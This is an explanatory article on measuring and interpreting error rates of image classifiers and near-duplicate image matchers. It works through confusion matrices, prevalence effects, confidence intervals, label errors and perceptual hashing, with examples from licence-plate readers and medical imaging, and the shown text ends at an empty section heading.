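# Errors in image recognition and near-duplicate matching: how to measure them, and what they mean for licence-plate reading and diagnosis

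## What image classifiers and image matchers do, and how their errors are counted

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a set of classes. It might sort photographs of skin into harmless moles and melanomas, or decide which letter or digit each character on a licence plate is. An image matcher takes a picture and finds the stored pictures that most resemble it, which is how a website can catch a new upload of a photograph it has already banned. The error rate of either program depends heavily on what is counted. Flock Safety claims that its plate-reading cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 passing plates, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), while the Roseville Police Department in California reports that 1,011 of its 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles, or 71%, were misreads.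 The 93% is a general company claim and not a measurement from Roseville. Even so, the two figures are compatible, because the first is a share of all plates and the second is a share of alerts, and the great majority of passing plates belong to vehicles the police are not looking for.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is usually three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each one has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A model learns from the 50,000 images in the training set, and researchers measure its errors on the 10,000 images in the test set, which they hold back from training. A classifier computes one score for each class from the pixel numbers.

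Stanford's *CS231n 10th Anniversary Lecture 2* (2025) works through the simplest version, with an image of only four pixels (56, 231, 24 and 2) and three classes: cat, dog and ship. Each class has four weights, one per pixel, and a constant called the bias. The weights for cat are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and its bias is 1.1, so the cat score is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

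The same steps give 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship. (The slide has 61.95 for ship, which leaves out that class's bias of −1.2.) Dog has the highest score, so the classifier's answer is "dog".

Classifiers in practical use are neural networks, which chain many layers of this kind, with other simple operations in between, and may have many millions of weights. A training program sets these weights. It runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times. The finished weights reflect whatever went along with the label "dog" in the training pictures, which may be the shape of the ears or the lawn in the background.

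Raw scores can be negative or huge, which makes them hard to read, so most classifiers pass them through a function called softmax. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines softmax as raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The outputs are never negative, add up to 1, and keep the order of the raw scores.

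A classifier that gives an output of 0.67 is not necessarily right 67% of the time, even though these numbers look like probabilities. Softmax would turn the four-pixel scores above into near-certainty of a dog, whatever the picture showed. The same classifier would also give a photograph of a bicycle shares of cat, dog and ship that add up to 1, because it has no other classes.

Many practical tasks have only two classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". The operator then chooses a threshold, and the program flags every image whose score reaches it.

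### From pixels to the nearest stored images

A matcher also starts with a neural network, but its useful output is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. The numbers are arranged so that similar images get similar lists. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open-source toolkit for searching embeddings and divides the work into two parts. The network's makers train it so that the distance between two embeddings fits the task. A separate program, the index, stores the embeddings of the whole collection. When a new picture arrives, the network computes its embedding and the index returns the closest stored embeddings. One of the paper's image datasets uses 96 numbers per picture, and "closest" can mean straight-line distance, calculated in 96 dimensions instead of three.

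Which images count as similar depends on what the network is trained to do. A network for finding copies of a photograph should place two different pictures of the Eiffel Tower far apart, while a network for recognising landmarks should place them close together. Matching the two pictures is therefore an error in copy detection but correct in landmark recognition.

*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) gives an example of the first type. Its network turns each picture into a list of numbers called a descriptor, or embedding. The system compares descriptors by cosine similarity, which is highest when they point in the same direction as vectors. Some pictures, such as a plain blue sky, resemble almost everything, so their raw similarities are high even when no copy exists. To correct for this, the system finds the new picture's nearest neighbours in a background set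 of images and subtracts a weighted part of its similarity to them from the raw score. A stored picture then scores high only if it resembles the new one more than the background images do. This correction consistently improved the results. Other matchers save space by storing a short binary code for each picture and counting the positions at which two codes differ, which is called the Hamming distance.

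An operator can search an index for the ten pictures nearest to a given one, or for every picture within a set distance of it. The choice affects errors because the first search always returns ten pictures, even when nothing in the collection resembles the given one, whereas the second can return none.

Douze and colleagues point out that matching errors have two separate sources. The network may place two copies far apart or two unrelated pictures close together. The index may also miss embeddings that are close. An exact search, which compares a new picture with every stored one, takes too long in a large collection, so faster methods compress the embeddings or skip parts of the collection. Suppose the network places 80 of 100 true copies within the set distance, and the index finds 95% of those. The user then gets about 76 of the 100. The published accuracy of an index usually covers only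 the search step, and is the share of the exact search's results that the faster search also found. An index with 95% accuracy may therefore still return mostly wrong pictures if the embeddings are poor.

### The confusion matrix

To count a classifier's errors, one needs images whose true class is known from a better source, such as a biopsy or a careful human reading. A two-class task has four combinations of true and assigned class, and the table that counts the images in each is called the confusion matrix. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) fills one in with data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. Its test divides the level of a protein in the blood by the volume of the prostate and flags a man if the result reaches 0.08. The test doesn't classify images, but the counting is the same for any program that applies a threshold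 to a score.

| | Significant cancer on biopsy | No significant cancer on biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the man | 489 (true positives) | 1,400 (false positives) |
| Test does not flag him | 10 (false negatives) | 263 (true negatives) |

Several different rates come out of these four numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags: 489 of 499, or 98%. Computer scientists usually call it recall.
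- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test correctly leaves unflagged: 263 of 1,663, or 16%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 489 of 1,889, or 26%. In work on search and matching its name is precision.
- Prevalence is the share of true cases among all items before anyone applies the test: 499 of 2,162, or 23%.
- The error rate, or misclassification rate, is the share of all items that the test gets wrong: 1,410 of 2,162, or 65%.

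So a test with 98% sensitivity gave the wrong answer for about two men in three. A positive result raised the chance of significant cancer only from 23% to 26%. A test can reach high sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone, so sensitivity means little without the specificity at the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.15 for these men increased specificity to 57% but reduced sensitivity to 72%.

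With more than two classes, the confusion matrix has one row and one column per class. A plate reader's matrix would have 36 of each, for ten digits and 26 letters. A large count in a cell pairing the letter O with the digit 0 would show that the system often confuses the two, which the overall error rate would not reveal. Some authors put the true classes in the rows and others put them in the columns, so readers need to check the labels before interpreting the counts.

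A matcher's errors are counted over pairs of pictures, and true pairs are extremely rare. If a collection of a million images contains one copy of the picture in question, a matcher that correctly rejects 99.99% of the unrelated images still returns about 100 of them, along with at most one real copy. This is why people who work on matching usually report precision and recall rather than specificity.

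### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test is right when the true condition is already known. A patient or a police officer has a positive result and wants to know whether it is correct. The probability that it is correct also depends on prevalence, or how common the condition is among the cases tested.

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 healthy ones, so 90 of its 585 alarms, or 15%, are right. In a specialist clinic where 20% of 10,000 patients are ill, the same classifier flags 1,800 of the 2,000 ill people and 400 of the 8,000 healthy ones, so 82% of its alarms are right.

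| Invented example, 10,000 people | 1% ill | 20% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 200 |
| Healthy and flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 82% |
| Error rate | 5.05% | 6% |

The same calculation in general form, which Monaghan and colleagues also give, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

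The numerator is the share of all people who are ill and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are healthy and flagged, so it is the share of all people who are flagged.

There is a shortcut for doing this in one's head. The classifier flags 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy people, so an ill person is 18 times as likely as a healthy one to set off an alarm. If there is one ill person for every 99 healthy ones, there will be 18 true alarms for every 99 false ones, and if there is one for every four, there will be 18 true alarms for every four false ones. Half of the alarms are right when there is one ill person for every 18 healthy ones, a prevalence of about 5%.

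When the condition is rare, improving specificity raises the positive predictive value far more than improving sensitivity does. In the group where 1% are ill, perfect sensitivity would add ten true alarms and raise the positive predictive value only from 15% to 17%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would reduce the false alarms from 495 to 99 and raise the positive predictive value to 48%.

The error rate is misleading here. It is slightly higher in the clinic, even though alarms there are far more likely to be correct. In the group with 1% ill, a program that never flagged anyone would miss every case, yet its error rate would be 1%, well below the classifier's 5.05%.

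Even people who work with tests every day find this hard. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of the participants got each problem wrong. The problem with the fewest wrong answers was multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing would have given 75% wrong. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The sample is small, and half of the problems accepted only the exact figure, allowing for rounding, so some of the wrong answers may have been close. But many earlier studies found similar results. In one, 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a similar problem about breast cancer. A common mistake is to take the sensitivity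 for the positive predictive value, and so to assume that if a test catches 90% of cases, 90% of its alarms are right.

All eight problems used percentages. Hefter and colleagues review earlier research which found that people do significantly better when problems use counts of people instead, although they still make some errors. When reporting a classifier's results to non-specialists, it helps to write "90 of 585 alarms were right" next to the percentages.

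The invented example keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat this as a fair assumption for practical purposes but note that it can fail. It simplifies the arithmetic, but relying on it is risky when a classifier moves from one hospital or camera to another.

Four things can change a measured error rate while the program stays the same. One is case mix, meaning how severe or obvious the cases are. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) report in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. Prevalence shifts the balance between missed cases and false alarms, which changes both the error rate and the share of alarms that are correct. Unfamiliar images, such as those from a new type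 of scanner, can push errors well above the rate on images like those in the training set. Copies of training images in the test set can make the measured error rate lower than the rate on new images, because the model may reproduce an answer it learned for the same image.

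## Measuring an error rate from a sample of images

Nobody can establish the true class of every image a system will handle, so a measured error rate is an estimate from a sample. The steps are, in order, to define the population of images and the unit to count, draw the sample, establish the true labels, count the errors, calculate an uncertainty interval, and break the result down by class and subgroup. Once the system is in use, its operators also need to check images it did not flag and measure again when conditions change.

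### Population, unit and sample

The population is every image to which the error rate should apply, such as all the brain scans a hospital makes in a year. It should include blurred and badly lit images if the system will have to process them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* (2026), a review of programs that detect tooth decay, lists the removal of technically difficult images as one reason published results may not carry over to other clinics.

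The unit of an error rate is whatever counts as one case. A patient's scan can produce dozens of images and a car can pass the same camera twice a day, so the error rates per image, per patient and per vehicle are different quantities. If a plate reader misreads one image in 100, and the misreads occur at random, then 95% of the cars that pass it 300 times a year will be misread at least once that year. The unit should match the decision that follows, such as which patient a doctor treats or which vehicle a police officer stops.

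The safest way to draw the sample is to list the whole population and pick images from the list with a random number generator. Taking the first 500 images in a folder is riskier because they may all come from one week or one scanner. A random sample will contain few examples of a rare class, about ten in 1,000 if the class makes up 1% of the population. The tester can instead draw a set number from each class, as long as they weight each class's error rate by its share of the population when calculating the overall rate.

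No patient in the sample should also appear in the training set. In *More slices, less truth*, Glavaški and Velicki (2022) measured an error rate of 2.06% on heart scans when the two sets shared patients and 46.80% when they did not.

### True labels, and mistakes in them

*Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues, 2026) is a review of programs that read dental X-rays. It accepted labels as true if they came from a single trained reader, a majority vote, a consensus discussion, a senior colleague's ruling, clinical examination, surgery or histology. It excluded studies in which the model under test had helped to produce the labels, because such a test is circular. Testing a model against labels from people who read the same X-ray measures only its agreement with those readers, who may all miss what the X-ray doesn't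 show.

Even widely used labels contain many mistakes. ImageNet is an image collection that researchers have used to compare classifiers since 2012. Each of its 50,000 validation images has one of 1,000 class labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to pick out 5,440 images with doubtful-looking labels and showed each one to five online workers, who rejected 2,916 of the labels, or 6% of the validation set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had a trained team relabel all 50,000 images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the classes.

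The new labels are also uncertain. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared them with an earlier relabelling by another team. The two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images, and their estimates of the share of wrong labels were 11.1% and 15.7%. EVA-02, the best classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, disagrees with the original labels on 8.7% of images. When the measured error rate is this low, a large part of it may come from errors in the labels.

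Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. Volkov and colleagues tested EffNetV2, which learned from labelled ImageNet-style pictures, and SigLIP2, which learned from pictures paired with text:

| Share of images classified correctly | EffNetV2 | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, 48,114 images | 87.07% | 85.82% |
| New labels, same images | 88.23% | 88.43% |
| One valid class, original label right (28,685 images) | 93.79% | 93.55% |
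| One valid class, original label wrong (2,763 images) | 36.74% | 42.96% |

EffNetV2 led SigLIP2 by 1.25 points on the original labels but trailed it by 0.20 on the new ones. The order changed because SigLIP2 is six points better on images whose original label was wrong, and its correct answers there were counted as errors under the original labels. Where the original label was right, the models are almost level (last two rows). The new scoring also accepts any valid class in a picture with several objects, which explains some of the change, though SigLIP2 leads on the single-class images too. Its overall lead is about 96 images in 48,114. These results suggest that the two models are about equal and that EffNetV2's earlier lead came from the labels.

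Such reversals seem to be confined to models that were already close. When Northcutt and colleagues removed the label errors they had found, the ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed largely the same. After Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 of the classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), a version of EffNetV2 fell from third to fifth of 13 models, while the top two kept their places. Northcutt and colleagues did find that, on the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels moved NASNet from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. But another model, ResNet-50, had supplied the proposed corrections, which probably favoured models similar to it.

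A tester with little time should first recheck the images that the classifier apparently got wrong. Among the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. But rechecking the apparent errors alone can only lower the measured error rate, because an image still counts as correct if the classifier agreed with a wrong label. The tester should therefore also recheck a random sample of the images that the classifier apparently got right.

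AI models cannot yet reliably replace people in checking image labels. Guo asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels in the ImageNet-A image collection. A human annotator, working without seeing any model's answers, found 14 wrong labels among 140 images. The two models together found one of those 14.

### Counting errors and attaching an interval

*Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a confusion matrix that serves well as a worked example. Their network sorts single slices of brain scans into four classes: no tumour and three kinds of tumour (glioma, meningioma and pituitary adenoma). They tested it on 995 slices.

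| True class | Called no tumour | Called glioma | Called meningioma | Called pituitary | Errors | Error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | 139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 139 | 0% (0–2.7%) |
| Glioma | 0 | 249 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 253 | 1.6% (0.6–4.0%) |
| Meningioma | 20 | 4 | 274 | 5 | 29 of 303 | 9.6% (6.7–13.4%) |
| Pituitary | 0 | 0 | 2 | 298 | 2 of 300 | 0.7% (0.2–2.4%) |
| All | 159 | 253 | 279 | 304 | 35 of 995 | 3.5% (2.5–4.9%) |

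Another 995 slices from the same population would have given a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this: if testers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's true error rate. The intervals in the table use a method called Wilson's. For an observed error rate p in n images, with z = 1.96, its two limits are

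(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 35/995 and n = 995, this gives 0.037 ± 0.012, or 2.5% to 4.9%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n). It gives nearly the same answer for all 995 slices together but is unreliable when errors are few. For the class without errors it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, although 139 slices without an error don't rule out a small error rate.

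In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on 19 models and 12 medical classification tasks. They fitted a distribution to each model's real outputs, treated it as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. For accuracy, Wilson's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, even with ten images. Wald's did poorly, and a third method, Clopper–Pearson, gave intervals wider than necessary. Beyond about 25 images, the choice of method mattered little, apart from the weaknesses of Wald's. The number of images mattered more, and a classification result typically needed about 250 for an interval ten percentage points wide. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many images.

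When a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives a quick upper bound on the error rate. *Missing data as data* (2022) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the rule that if an event does not occur in n cases, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. If the true error rate is p, the chance of reading n images in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing that a system errs less than once in 1,000 images therefore takes 3,000 images without a mistake. One mistake among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and getting it back to 1 in 1,000 takes a total of about 4,700 images with no further mistake.

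### Breaking the result down by class and subgroup

The overall error rate of 3.5% describes none of the four classes well. Meningiomas make up 30% of the slices but account for 29 of the 35 errors. The network classified 20 of those 29 as "no tumour", which is far worse for a patient than the wrong kind of tumour. The error rate within each predicted class (column) matters as well as the rate within each true class (row). The network classified every tumour-free slice correctly, yet 20 of its 159 "no tumour" results, or 13%, were wrong.

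A breakdown by class also lets readers adapt a result to their own mix of cases. In this test set, 86% of the slices show a tumour. If only 10% did, with the same proportions of the three kinds and the same error rate for each class, the overall error rate would be 0.4%, but the network would still get one meningioma slice in ten wrong.

Subgroups can span several classes, as when images are grouped by scanner or camera model, by day or night, or by the patient's age or sex. Volkov and colleagues found that EffNetV2 correctly classified 88.8% of images with one valid class, but only 79.0% of the 410 among them that showed a toy, drawing or other imitation of the object. This subgroup is so small that the gap barely affects the average over the whole test set.

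Small subgroups need their own intervals, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024), a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies within them too. A system that makes no errors on 30 night-time images could still have an error rate of about 10% at night. Choosing the subgroups before looking at the results also helps, because a tester who compares 20 subgroups with the rest should expect about one to look unusual by chance, even if the system's error rate is the same in all of them.

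### Images that come in clusters

All these intervals assume that errors on different images are independent. This is often false for slices through the same tumour, since a network that misses the tumour in one slice will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, r. It is 0 if errors on images of the same patient are no more alike than errors on images of different patients, and 1 if the network gets each patient's images either all right or all wrong.

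With an average of m images per patient, the variance of the measured error rate grows by a factor called the design effect, which is about 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With five images per patient and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 1,000 images count as about 333 independent images. With r = 1, they count as 200, the number of patients. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (2006) also notes that if everyone in a cluster is identical, measuring more than one of them adds nothing.

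Huang and colleagues could not make this correction, because their dataset has no patient identifiers. They tried to group the images by patient using image similarity, but on a dataset with known patients this method found only 5.8% of the pairs that came from the same patient. If we guess that there are five slices per patient and that r = 0.5, the interval for their overall error rate widens from 2.5–4.9% to about 2.0–6.1%. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* (2026) handles the same problem in hospital records by repeating the calculation over a range of cluster sizes and correlations, which shows how strong the clustering would have to be to overturn a result.

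When the images have patient identifiers, resampling avoids the need to guess r. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (2017) recommends it for radiology. A program randomly draws as many patients as the original sample had, allowing repeats. It keeps all the images of each patient drawn and recomputes the result. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works badly with only a handful of patients. The 46.80% error rate that Glavaški and Velicki reported comes from images of just four people, so it shows that the error was large but gives little information about its exact size.

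Many published intervals don't account for this problem. The review of tooth-decay programs found that many studies treated several teeth or images from one person as independent. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* (2026) gives Wilson intervals calculated per image and states that the number of images from each patient was unknown. Such intervals are best read as the narrowest that could be justified.

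### Checking what the system did not flag

Once a system is in use, people usually check only the items it flags. A doctor orders a biopsy after a positive scan, and an officer looks at the plate after an alert. Cases the system missed never enter the records, so any sensitivity computed from those records is too high, an error called verification bias. The Roseville figures cover only the city's alerts, so they can show how many were misreads but not how many stolen cars passed the cameras without an alert.

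The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged images as well. Suppose a program screens 10,000 images and flags 200, and reviewers confirm 150 of the flags. The reviewers then check 500 of the 9,800 unflagged images and find five missed cases. Each sampled image represents 19.6 unflagged ones, so the estimated total is about 98 misses, and the estimated sensitivity is 150 out of 248, or 60%. The Wilson interval for five in 500 is 0.4% to 2.3%, which corresponds to between 42 and 227 misses and a sensitivity between 40% and 78%. If the reviewers had found no missed cases, the upper limit by the rule of three would still be about 59 misses.

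Missed cases often have scores just below the threshold, so sampling more heavily there finds more misses for the same effort. The estimate must then weight each miss by the inverse of the sampling rate in its score band. Low-scoring images still need to be sampled too. If reviewers check 250 of 9,000 low-scoring images and find no misses, as many as 108 could remain. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged images mixed together, without knowing which are which.

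Checking unflagged images raised Northcutt and colleagues' estimate of the label error rate from 6% to about 20%. The 6% counted only images that their program had flagged. Experts then examined one randomly chosen unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and found a label problem in 16% of them. Since 89% of all images were unflagged, this added about 14 percentage points. In more than half of the newly found cases, the given label was correct but a second one also fitted, so a definition of error that excluded these cases would give a smaller rise.

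### When to measure again

An error rate measured on one sample may not hold under other conditions. A new camera, a new scanner or a software update changes the images or the program. A new season can also change the images, through low sun, snow on licence plates or longer nights. When Huang and colleagues tested their network on 1,612 tumour slices from three other public collections, the share it classified correctly fell from 96.5% to 41.9%. Those collections differed in image processing and label definitions, and they had no tumour-free slices, so the fall cannot be attributed to a single cause. Such tests are still uncommon. Only two of the 16 publications that Hashim and colleagues reviewed used an external test set.

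The new sample has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. Six errors in 100 images is a rate of 6%, but the interval runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. Because that range includes the earlier rate of 3.5%, the sample could not show that the system had got worse. Thirty errors in 500 images is also 6%, and compared with the earlier 35 in 995, it would be just enough to show a change.

A software update allows a more sensitive test, because the old and new versions can run on the same images. The test uses only the images that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of their network this way, one trained to classify and outline tumours and one trained only to classify. Only the first was right on 15 slices, and only the second on five. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, as with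 20 tosses of a fair coin. This calculation again treats slices as independent.

If operators monitoring a system recompute an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stop as soon as it looks satisfactory, the final interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. They can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by using confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) used confidence sequences to check image labels. To estimate precision in the three worst classes to within a quarter of its value, they needed a median of 3,850 checked labels with the better of their two sampling schemes and 6,550 with the other.

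## Finding near-duplicate images

Before measuring an error rate, a tester needs to find any copies of training images in the test set. Copies are often not identical files, since one may be smaller than the other, carry a logo, or come from a second scan of the same page. How similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates depends on the purpose. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) assembled 103.8 million pictures for training image generators. They removed crops and recoloured copies but kept different frames from the same series of photographs, for variety. Someone checking a medical test set would have to treat two frames of the same patient as a match. Methods range from checksums, which find only identical files, to general embeddings, which also return pictures that merely look alike.

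### Checksums for identical files

A checksum is a short code computed from every byte of a file. Identical files always have the same checksum, so sorting the checksums finds them even in a huge collection. Different files can also share a checksum, but with modern checksums this almost never happens. In *Double Trouble?*, Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024) computed checksums for five collections of face photographs, then compared the matching files byte by byte to rule out coincidences. They found exact copies in all five, which suggests that the makers of the collections had never run this check.

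Changing a single byte of a file produces an unrelated checksum, so checksums cannot match a photograph to a copy with different compression or an edited date. A checksum computed from the pixels alone still matches if only the date was edited, but not if the photograph was saved again with different compression.

### The 64-bit perceptual hash

A perceptual hash is also a short code, but similar pictures get similar codes. Aubin and colleagues used a common version called pHash, which has five steps:

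1. Convert the picture to greyscale.
2. Shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels, which leaves 1,024 brightness values.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform. This rewrites the picture as a sum of 1,024 wave patterns, from uniform grey through broad bands of light and dark to very fine checks. The result is a 32 × 32 table of numbers, each giving the strength of one pattern.
4. Keep only the 8 × 8 block in the top left corner, which holds the 64 numbers for the broadest patterns.
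5. Find the median of these 64 numbers. Write 1 for every number above it and 0 for every other number.

The Hamming distance between two pictures' codes, which runs from 0 to 64, then measures how similar the pictures are. Resizing and compression mostly change fine detail, which step 4 discards, so the distance stays small. In Aubin and colleagues' examples, pictures two bits apart were copies that looked identical, and pictures four bits apart were copies with slight changes in resolution or colour. The hash and a check for repeated web addresses together removed about 21.6 million images.

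The method usually fails to match a picture with its mirror image. Mirroring keeps the strength of every wave pattern but reverses the sign of the half of the 64 that are not symmetrical from left to right. Because the median is usually close to zero, reversing a sign usually changes the corresponding bit. The mirrored copy is therefore about 32 bits from the original, which is also the typical distance between unrelated pictures. Rotation has a similar effect, and cropping shifts everything in the picture relative to the grid.

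Hashing flipped and rotated versions of each picture makes it possible to match flips and quarter turns. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023) did this with 280,741 satellite pictures in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*. They used a 64-bit hash that compares the numbers with their mean instead of their median, and counted only identical codes as matches. Without the extra versions, 59% of the pictures matched another in the collection. Adding copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flipped both ways raised the figure to 90%. This method doesn't work for crops, because there are too many possible ones to try.

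The hash also matches unrelated pictures. Aubin and colleagues found groups of them whose hashes were only one bit apart. One group consisted of horizontal stripe patterns. Another contained a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, and a third had a pill icon, a shoe and an SD card centred on white. The hash shrinks each image and removes fine detail, which reduces both the shoe and the SD card to a patch in the middle of an empty background. Adimoolam and colleagues found that the few apparent copies in two other collections of aerial and satellite pictures were different stretches of water or grassland, or tiles with no data.

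### Learned embeddings

Copy-detection networks are meant to find altered copies that the hash misses. During training, a program makes altered copies of each picture and adjusts the network until their embeddings lie close together and those of other pictures lie further away. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* describes one such network, SSCD, which represents a picture by 512 numbers. After hashing, Aubin and colleagues used SSCD to remove another 5.22 million images, including copies that were flipped, cropped or watermarked or had altered backgrounds.

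General embeddings come from networks with a broader purpose. CLIP and its relatives learned to match pictures with captions, so they tend to place different pictures of the same kind of thing close together. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that extracted 43.7 million pictures from scanned library books, compared the methods on 376 images:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Images per second |
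|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 93% | 82% | 123 |
| OpenCLIP | 72% | 76% | 130 |
| CLIP | 75% | 58% | 104 |
| SigLIP 2 | 54% | 66% | 80 |
| Perceptual hash, 64 bits | 77% | 44% | 289 |
| Perceptual hash, 256 bits | 81% | 65% | 278 |
| Perceptual hash, 576 bits | 80% | 64% | 268 |

Each method used the threshold that worked best on these same images, so all the figures are probably somewhat better than they would be on new images. Even so, the gap between SSCD and the general embeddings is large. Lengthening the hash helped up to 256 bits, but not beyond that.

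The text in a picture has little effect on SSCD's similarity score. Aubin and colleagues show two bar charts made from the same template that score 0.92 despite having different titles and unrelated data. Two pictures with the same portrait but different quotations score 0.91. Both scores are far above the project's threshold of 0.75, so the program would delete one picture from each pair. The charts' hashes differ by 20 bits, which correctly separates them, but the hashes of the quotation pictures differ by only four.

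Whether such matches are errors depends on the definition of a near-duplicate. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, counts two forms with the same template and different entries as near-duplicates. By that definition, SSCD would be right about the charts and the hash would be wrong. The audit also found that two scans of the same page often have different hashes because of scanner noise and small distortions. Its method therefore goes beyond hashing and counts two pages as duplicates only if their text is sufficiently similar and at least 100 small visual details, such as the corners of letters, match.

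### Searching without comparing every pair

A collection of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 10¹⁵ for the 43.7 million pictures in *Institutional Books*. The project therefore used approximate nearest-neighbour indexes, which skip most comparisons but miss some matches.

To compare hashes, the project cut each 144-bit code into six pieces of 24 bits and compared only codes with at least one identical piece. If the codes were random, only two or three of them would share any given piece. Two codes that differ in up to five positions always have an identical piece, because five differences cannot affect all six pieces. But the project's threshold was 16 differences. The index misses about 74% of pairs with 16 differences at random positions, because every piece contains at least one difference, so the search can be much stricter than the stated threshold.

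For embeddings, the project used a graph index called HNSW, which links each embedding to a small number of others near it. A search moves from embedding to linked embedding, getting closer to the query each time, and stops when no link leads closer, so it can miss a better match elsewhere. The project kept at most 30 neighbours per picture, and Aubin and colleagues kept 64. If a picture has 500 copies, most of them won't be among those kept, although other copies may still connect them to it.

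### How false matches multiply

Comparing every pair in a collection of a million images takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, so even a rate of one false match per million comparisons produces about 500,000 false matches. If the collection also has 100,000 genuine duplicate pairs and the program finds them all, only one in six of its matches is correct.

| Task | Comparisons | False matches at one per million |
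|---|---|---|
| One query against 10 million images | 10⁷ | 10 |
| 10,000 test images against a million training images | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 |
| Every pair among a million images | 5 × 10¹¹ | 500,000 |

The ten false matches for a single query matter most when someone wants to use a match as evidence about a particular car or patient. When a program compares all pairs, the number of false matches grows with the square of the collection's size, so ten times as many images give 100 times as many false matches, but only ten times as many true ones if the share of images with a copy stays the same. A fast index doesn't solve this, because it skips pairs that are far apart. False matches are close together, so the index finds them about as easily as true ones.

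The length of a code is a poor predictor of its false-match rate. If the bits of a 64-bit hash were random and independent, two unrelated images would differ by at most eight bits about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. A million images would produce only about 140 false pairs. Real collections contain many pictures with similar layouts, such as products on white backgrounds, so the true number can be far higher. The only way to find the false-match rate is to measure it on unrelated images of the kind the system will handle.

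### Choosing the threshold

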